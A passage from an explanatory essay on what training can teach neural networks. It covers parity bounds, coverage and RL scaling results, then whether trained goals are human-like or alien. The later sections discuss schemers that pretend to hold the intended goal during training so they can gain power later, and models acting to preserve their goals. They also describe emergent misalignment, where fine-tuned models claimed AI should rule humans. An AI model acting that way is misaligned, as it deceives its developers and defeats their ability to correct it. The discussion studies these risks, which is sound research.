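| Polynomial in 100 inputs, fixed kernel | One more degree |
| Parity of three unknown switches | A wall of 500 switches instead of 50 |
| Parity of a few unknown switches out of 50 | Six relevant switches instead of three |
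| Parity of an unknown subset of any size | Ten more switches |
| Lock with a success-only reward, random start | Ten more turns |
| Goals that earn identical rewards | Nothing |

The figure for rare situations is the square root of 1,000 because random variation in the rewards shrinks with the square root of the number of nights. The figure in the first row depends heavily on the number of input coordinates. If the pattern on circles and spheres continues, a thousandfold budget only doubles the highest reachable frequency for a target with ten input coordinates.

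The last row concerns more data of the same kind, such as a billion more nights with an untouched camera.

### Trading width for data

An engineer can spend a budget on more examples, a wider network or more training steps. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied how far one can replace another in learning sparse parities. They began with a version of the statistical query bound. If training is to succeed with probability δ whichever switches matter, then roughly

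weights × steps × examples ≥ ½ × δ × (number of possible subsets).

The δ means that an engineer can use fewer resources per run by accepting a lower chance of success. A run with a 1% chance of success may use a hundredth of the resources, but the engineer would then need about a hundred runs on average to get one success.

Width can replace data because a wider network is more likely to contain a neuron that starts out with the right connections. Suppose four of 1,000 switches matter and each neuron starts out connected to 100 switches at random. About one neuron in 10,000 is connected to all four. It can identify them using about 100³, or a million, examples, while a neuron connected to every switch needs about 1,000³, or a billion. (Both figures leave out factors that the two cases share.) A network with tens of thousands of neurons probably contains such a neuron, so it can learn from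 a thousandth as much data. In the kernel regime, width can't replace data this way. If k of n switches matter, the number of examples must grow like nᵏ however wide the network is, because training cannot pick out these neurons and strengthen their features.

Edelman and colleagues carried out about 200,000 training runs, using networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons and 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and training steps. More data usually helped too, but at some widths it made training slower or less reliable. They also tried wide networks with few starting connections on 16 real classification tasks, and some did better than carefully tuned random forests, a standard method for such data.

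Widening a network helps less and less when examples are unlimited. Barak and colleagues gave their networks fresh examples at every step, and the time needed to learn a parity of three switches out of 40 levelled off as the networks became wider. More neurons can make up for fewer examples, but the total computation needed still rises steeply with each relevant switch.

### The coverage principle

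When rewards are sparse, better pretraining can help much more than additional reinforcement learning. A robot that turns the dial at random opens the 20-turn lock once in a million attempts. If pretraining has taught it enough about locks to get each turn right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. The success rate still falls exponentially as the number of turns grows, but much more slowly. For 100 turns, the chance is about one in 38,000, compared with one in 10³⁰ for random turning.

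Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why ordinary pretraining has this effect. For a budget of N attempts, they call a response badly covered if it is at least N times more probable in the training data than under the model. They prove that sampling about N responses and keeping the best succeeds if and only if a response drawn from the data is unlikely to be badly covered. Reinforcement learning needs similar coverage because it can reinforce only what the model samples.

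The paper's main result is that predicting the next word improves coverage faster than it reduces the loss. Suppose the robot learns to predict what happens in the building each night. Fire drills happen on one night in 10,000, and the robot has seen 1,000 nights without one. If it gives drills a probability of zero, its expected loss is infinite, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. But its coverage is poor on only one night in 10,000. Good average coverage can therefore leave out the rare event that an engineer cares about.

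The loss is also misleading for long responses, because small errors add up. If a model's excess loss (the part a perfect model would avoid) is 0.01 per word, it comes to 10 over 1,000 words. The simplest bound that Chen and colleagues derive from the loss then requires about 10⁴⁴ attempts to guarantee that no more than 10% of responses are badly covered. In their experiments on a graph problem, the excess loss grew with response length but coverage did not get worse. They also found that coverage sometimes deteriorated late in training while the loss kept improving, so the model with the lowest loss is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

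All of this assumes that good responses already have a reasonable probability in the pretraining data. That may well be true for text about locks and diamonds, but no amount of text covers a secret set of switches that nobody has written about.

### Measurements of model size and coverage

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how coverage grows with pretraining. They tested models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion weights, on 128 school mathematics problems. They fitted the formula

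−log(pass@k) = E + A/C^α,

where C is the pretraining compute and E, A and α depend on k. For a single attempt, α was 0.121 and E was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the score above about 14%. For 10,000 attempts, α was 0.375 and E was zero. At that rate, if a model solves 37% of the problems within 10,000 attempts, a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute raises this to about 93%. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses at a number.

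The 14% ceiling applies to one family of models and its training data. Clay and colleagues used an OLMo 3 model that solved 86% of problems from the same collection. A fitted ceiling is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit.

Other comparisons also favour larger models:

- In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), a base model with 1.7 billion weights solved 51.2% of problems within 256 attempts. One with 4 billion solved 63.3%, although about a fifth of its responses ran past the length limit.
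- In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights made little early progress under a success-only reward, while one with 7 billion learned quickly.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied pretraining and reinforcement learning together. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human chess games and then rewarded them only for solving a whole chess puzzle. A model's pretraining loss predicted its score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score by a roughly fixed amount until the score neared its ceiling, and this amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. They found the same pattern in a mathematics model with 1 billion weights.

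In all but the smallest of the models compared, reinforcement learning hardly improved pass@16, and additional pretraining often improved it more than reinforcement learning did. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

The benefit of size for reinforcement learning levels off. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on mathematics problems. The failure rate fell as a power of the compute, with an exponent of K/(1 + N₀/N) for a model with N weights, where K is the maximum exponent and N₀ is the size at which a model has half of it. A model ten times larger than N₀ has 91% of the maximum, and one a hundred times larger has 99%. The gains began to diminish beyond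 32 billion weights. Training on mathematics barely helped with programming, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

More reinforcement learning can narrow what a model can do. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), a Qwen2.5-Math model with 7 billion weights can fall behind one with 1.5 billion after such training, if both get many attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports effects in both directions. Training on mathematics usually lowered the share of mathematics problems solved within 1,024 attempts. It raised that share from 34% to 51% on a planning task that the base model rarely solved. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the change on a programming benchmark.

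### When a few hundred examples replace scale

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether knowing every step of a task is enough for reinforcement learning to succeed. Three small language models learned to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and to add 3 to the first digit. They performed each operation almost perfectly but had never practised combining them. None solved any of 150 test problems that required combinations, even with 64 attempts at each.

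Two of the models still scored zero after reinforcement learning. The third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48%. According to its logs, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, so a few rare successes were enough for it to learn from. Qu then gave each model 300 worked examples of combinations. With these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had scored zero, solved 19% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 87% after.

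For such a task, 300 examples can help more than making many more attempts. Step-by-step supervision has a similar advantage for parity if someone knows which switches matter.

### What benchmark scores show

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best AI score on it rose from 2% at the start of 2025, or 24% counting OpenAI's o3, to 40.7% at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

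Training can therefore teach many tasks that seemed far off in 2024. A model's failure at a task today is poor evidence that training can never teach it, unless an argument like the one for parity also applies. The parity bound still holds, because it limits learning from averages and does not limit step-by-step reasoning.

These scores measure abilities, and the same ability can serve different goals. A robot that understands cameras could use that knowledge to protect the diamond or to fake the camera's picture of it. Some of the models trained on questions whose answer was always A could still solve the problems, but chose A anyway. A high score shows that a model can find the correct answers under test conditions, but not whether it would pursue them if something else earned more reward.

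Greater ability should make it easier to instill goals that people can describe, because a more capable model understands more descriptions and can compute what they require. But such a model may also recognise that it is being trained and act in ways that preserve its present goals.

### Which limits scale moves

More parameters, data and compute readily push back a limit when the amount required grows as a low power of the difficulty. This is true of rapidly varying targets with few inputs, parities of two or three binary inputs, situations that are rare but do occur in training, and sparse rewards when the base model already succeeds occasionally.

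When the resources needed to learn a target grow exponentially with its size, adding parameters, data or compute increases the largest learnable size only logarithmically. Examples are the parity of a large secret subset of the input bits and a long sequence of actions that a robot can find only by chance. Pseudorandom functions are another example if the best attack is to try every key, since a designer can cancel a thousandfold increase in compute by adding ten bits to the key. For these targets, providing worked steps or a list of the relevant input bits helps far more than adding parameters, data or compute.

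If several goals earn the same reward in every training episode, the reward does not favor any of them, at any scale. A larger model may learn a different one because its starting weights and pretrained concepts are different, but the reward does not make that goal more likely to be the one the engineer intended.

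## Whether trainable goals are more human-like or more alien

When several goals earn the same reward, the starting weights and the biases of training determine which one a system acquires. That goal might be something a person could want, such as diamonds, money or praise, or something no person has ever wanted, such as a particular pattern of light on the system's camera sensor.

A system can understand what people value without pursuing it. A con artist, for example, understands what the victims value but wants something else. So even if networks learn human concepts, they may not acquire human goals, though the concepts could make those goals easier to instill through training.

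### Whether networks learn human concepts

In 2021, John Wentworth proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but their individual motions hardly affect anything far away, so a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to predict the air's effects there. Wentworth conjectures that most of the world can be summarised in this way, that human concepts largely match the summaries, and that many kinds of mind would therefore learn the same concepts.

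Minyoung Huh and colleagues presented evidence of such convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They compared language models with image models on captioned pictures. For each item, they listed the ten others that each model represented most similarly, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models agreed more with image models. The highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

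Later work supports part of this. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one model's representations of text into another's without matched examples, which works only if the two are arranged similarly. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that larger networks get higher similarity scores even without real agreement. Correcting for this removed most of the convergence in overall geometry, but the networks still agreed about which items are neighbours.

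That is reasonable evidence that different networks group ordinary things in similar ways. It is weaker evidence for Wentworth's hypothesis, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. The networks may have converged on what people notice rather than on divisions that any mind would find.

This distinction may not matter much for language models, since they learn from human text anyway. Quintin Pope uses this point in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* to answer Yudkowsky's argument that human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. Pope argues that real data also occupy a small part of the space of possible data, and that AI systems trained on human text should end up in a similarly small region, close to human minds.

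### Goals as by-products of training

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI systems to have strange goals even if those systems understand people well. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, or most likely a mixture of many such things. In training, all of these preferences lead it to paint the barn red. If the AI became much more intelligent and gained control over its surroundings, it could satisfy them in ways that have nothing to do with barns.

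Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce but did not make them want as many children as possible. In an informal online poll, they asked whether people would pay $1 so that a million children would each be born with one of the payer's chromosomes. Genetically, this is equivalent to having about 21,700 children, yet 49% of more than 1,500 respondents refused. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the offer came from a "shady superbeing".

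Yudkowsky and Soares think today's chatbots are similar. On another page of the supplement, they describe AI systems as steering in alien directions that mostly coincide with helpfulness. Ordinary use cannot reveal the difference, so they look for it in unusual cases.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that evolution could not have aimed people directly at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had that concept. A language model, by contrast, has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before fine-tuning begins. He adds that anyone who treats a chatbot's bizarre behaviour as evidence of alien goals should also treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence against them. In the misbehaviour he had seen, models mostly pursued recognisable ends, such as finishing a task or staying in operation.

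Carlsmith still finds it plausible that the motives of current systems are strange, but he disagrees about the consequences. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they are reliable enough to use. A robot with alien motives could likewise be safe if it refused to do harm in the situations it actually met, which requires much less than wanting the same future as people do. But he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on this in systems more intelligent than humans.

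### Counting schemers

A *schemer* is a system that pretends during training to have the intended goal so that it can gain power later. In an earlier report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examines an argument that schemers are likely because so many goals could motivate scheming.

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting coins, getting something that nearly always accompanies coins, or earning the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because collecting coins for now may stop the developers from changing that goal. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming, so according to the *strict counting argument*, training will probably produce a schemer unless there is some reason to expect otherwise.

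Carlsmith doubts that this follows. Factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of candidates, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run might have more than a million steps. This works only if training can act on some difference between scheming models and others, such as the extra computation that scheming requires.

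He gives more weight to a *hazy counting argument*: many goals would lead to scheming, and nobody knows which kinds of model training favours, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits this version is informal and unprincipled.

### A parody about memorizing

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions of the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), published on the AI Optimists blog. They point out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always memorize their training data. There are far more ways to memorize than to generalize, because a network that memorizes can answer new questions in any way, while one that generalizes has to give particular answers.

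One example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two numbers of up to four digits. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function picked at random from those that fit the training problems would get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. Trained networks nevertheless generalize to new problems.

Networks can memorize their training data without learning to generalize from it. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to fit their training data but fail on new images. The resulting weights were often close to those found by ordinary training. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new images, while nearby weights that fitted the training data almost perfectly scored below 53% (chance was 50%).

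Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. But the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line drawn across a circle, from edge to edge, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle.

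- If we choose the two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose the line's distance from the centre at random, it is 1/2.
- If we choose the line's midpoint at random, it is 1/4.

The answer depends on how one separates human-like goals from alien ones, and the meaning of a "random goal" depends on the training process. In the comments, a reader replied that friendly goals are rare under almost any way of sampling that does not build them in. The original poster answered that legs are also rare among all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse, but evolution produces legs without much difficulty.

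Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained system contains a separate goal that one could count. They imagine a hospital program that generates many surgical plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching through more plans might lead it to recommend endless cleaning and no surgery, but they see no reason to expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling operations. Carlsmith replies that people do act on explicit goals, for example when they buy a plane ticket because they want to go to New York, and that AI systems could come to do the same.

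### What to count instead

According to Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the parody fails because it counts functions instead of the programs or weights that produce them. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits. If a general rule for addition takes 100 bits, the other 900 can have any values, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs implement the rule. If memorizing the training answers takes 600 bits, only 400 remain for everything else, including the answers to new problems, so there are at most 2⁴⁰⁰ memorizing programs in total.

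Generalizing is far more likely than memorizing when we count weights. This agrees with experiments in which networks with random weights usually computed simple functions. The parody therefore does not refute counting arguments about weights. But nobody has shown that schemers outnumber other models by this count, and we know too little about which weights produce which goals to tell.

Carlsmith grants that hazy counting would have led people to expect memorizing, but he denies that this mistake is much evidence about scheming. If you know only that Bob lives in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, it is sensible to guess that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he went golfing last week, although the city has more cinemas than golf courses, gives you little reason to change that guess.

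To extend their evidence to scheming, Belrose and Pope need a property that training favours and schemers lack, which rules out consistent behaviour on old and new data because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. They suggest spectral bias, since a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that nobody can stop it. Spectral bias would make scheming hard to learn from raw inputs. But, as with the rule about signed contracts, scheming would be much easier to learn for a network that already represents whether anyone is watching. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which seems too confident given how little is known.

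### How much a simple goal saves

A related argument is based on simplicity. Many different goals can motivate a schemer, so training could select a very simple one. A system that sincerely pursues the intended goal must have that specific goal, even if simpler ones exist.

Carlsmith estimates how much this would save. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the total. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to imitate it. The saving is only the extra weights needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal.

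A model could specify its goal with a pointer to a concept it already has, an instruction such as "pursue concept number 12,634". If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 10¹⁵, the pointer needs at most 50 bits. At one weight per bit, the simplest scheming goal saves at most 50 weights out of a trillion. Carlsmith therefore thinks the advantage of a simpler goal is probably very small.

That is right if simplicity matters only because it frees weights for other uses. But if each extra bit halves the probability that training finds a goal, a goal that is 50 bits simpler is about 10¹⁵ times as likely to be found. The experiments with random weights suggest that something like this holds for whole functions, but nobody knows whether it holds for pointers inside a trained model.

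Carlsmith also notes that if "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a strong bias towards simplicity would produce systems with that goal, even if training focused entirely on gold coins. He is sceptical of this prediction. One could reply that training makes the concepts it uses easier to turn into goals, but that would also make it easier for the system to acquire the intended goal.

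### Random weights or a pretrained model

The dispute depends mostly on whether we measure simplicity from random weights or from a model that already has many human concepts.

When training starts from random weights, the simplest goals have no human content. "Keep the sensor reading high" requires only the sensor, while "keep the diamond in the vault" requires concepts of diamonds, vaults and theft. A pretrained language model already has those concepts, so adding the goal of protecting the diamond might take no more bits than adding the goal of maximizing hydrogen, and fewer than adding a goal for which the model has no concept.

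In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a reader who thought friendly goals were rare gave some invented odds. A superintelligent network with random weights might have only a 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of being friendly. Building it from a pretrained model might raise the chance to about 20%, and further training might raise it to about 50%. Someone with this view can accept the counting argument for random networks and still think that whether a trained network is friendly depends mostly on the details of training.

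The case for alien goals therefore also depends on either how simple a goal is to learn from scratch still mattering after pretraining, or later training being extensive enough to build new motives. The case for human-like goals depends on human concepts being the easiest to connect to behaviour, which their presence in the network does not guarantee. Even if they are the easiest, training may instill an unintended goal made of human concepts, such as convincing the engineer that the diamond is safe.

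*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is more optimistic, arguing that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge and have no goals except those users give them. But human text describes swindlers as well as honest people. A model that predicts both has to represent the values of both, and further training can change which values it acts on.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues demonstrated such a change in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set. It suggested dangerous activities to users who said they were bored, and claimed that AI should rule over humans. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure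 code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. Researchers at OpenAI later found an internal feature associated with toxic personalities that strongly predicted the effect. They argue that fine-tuning makes the model behave more like a kind of bad character it learned about in pretraining.

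The badness is recognisably human. One data set that produces the effect contains only sequences of numbers, including 666, a number that is sinister only because of its place in human culture. (A model told to be malicious had generated the sequences, so they may also have carried less obvious signals.)

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) cites a finding by Anna Soligo and colleagues that becoming harmful in general is an easier and more stable solution for a model than becoming harmful only in the narrow area it is trained on. This would be surprising for a network with random weights and no concept of harm. But a pretrained model already has the general concept, so making an exception for every other topic probably adds complexity.

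Zhang and colleagues looked for other causes by fine-tuning open models with 32 billion weights. Misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell, and changing the learning-rate schedule did not help a model learn the narrow data without becoming broadly misaligned. They also compared each fine-tuned model with its pretrained version from before any safety training. Across harmful questions and ordinary user questions, the average correlation between the two models' harmlessness scores was 0.30. This accounts for only about 9% of the variation, but it suggests that fine-tuning partly restores behavior from before safety training.

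An experiment that trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum also supports this. The lowest-rated answers made models broadly misaligned, but so did the highest-rated ones, to a lesser degree. Since good chemistry answers don't suggest a bad character, some of the effect probably comes from models losing earlier safety training rather than adopting such a character.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how robust the effect is. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round of risky advice made the model misaligned, as expected. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made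 the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

The effect is real in these experiments, but it depends on superficial features of the data. An engineer who seemed to fix a robot's behaviour with a few good examples might have taught it only to give longer answers. It also seems premature to say these models acquired a new goal. They gave harmful answers more often, but the experiments did not test whether they pursued any particular outcome across situations.

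### Preferences in language models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for goals more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving some money or saving a life. They then fitted each outcome with an average score μ and a spread σ, so that the probability of preferring outcome 1 to outcome 2 is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

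where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. If the average scores differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better, and their preferences contained fewer cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Larger models' preferences were also more alike. Some preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. Developers probably didn't intend this, but humans also rank people by nationality.

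Critics doubt that such surveys measure stable values. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that language models' answers to questions about cultural values varied greatly with how the questions were presented. Even consistent answers to forced choices don't establish that a model has a goal, because a model that doesn't care about any of the outcomes but always picks the one that comes first in the alphabet would have perfectly consistent preferences. Better evidence would be a model that gives something up to get what it says it prefers, in tasks where nobody asks about its preferences.

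These surveys are also poorly suited to finding alien goals, because people write the options. A robot that cared most about some pattern in its sensor readings would still have to choose between money and lives, and its answers might look human.
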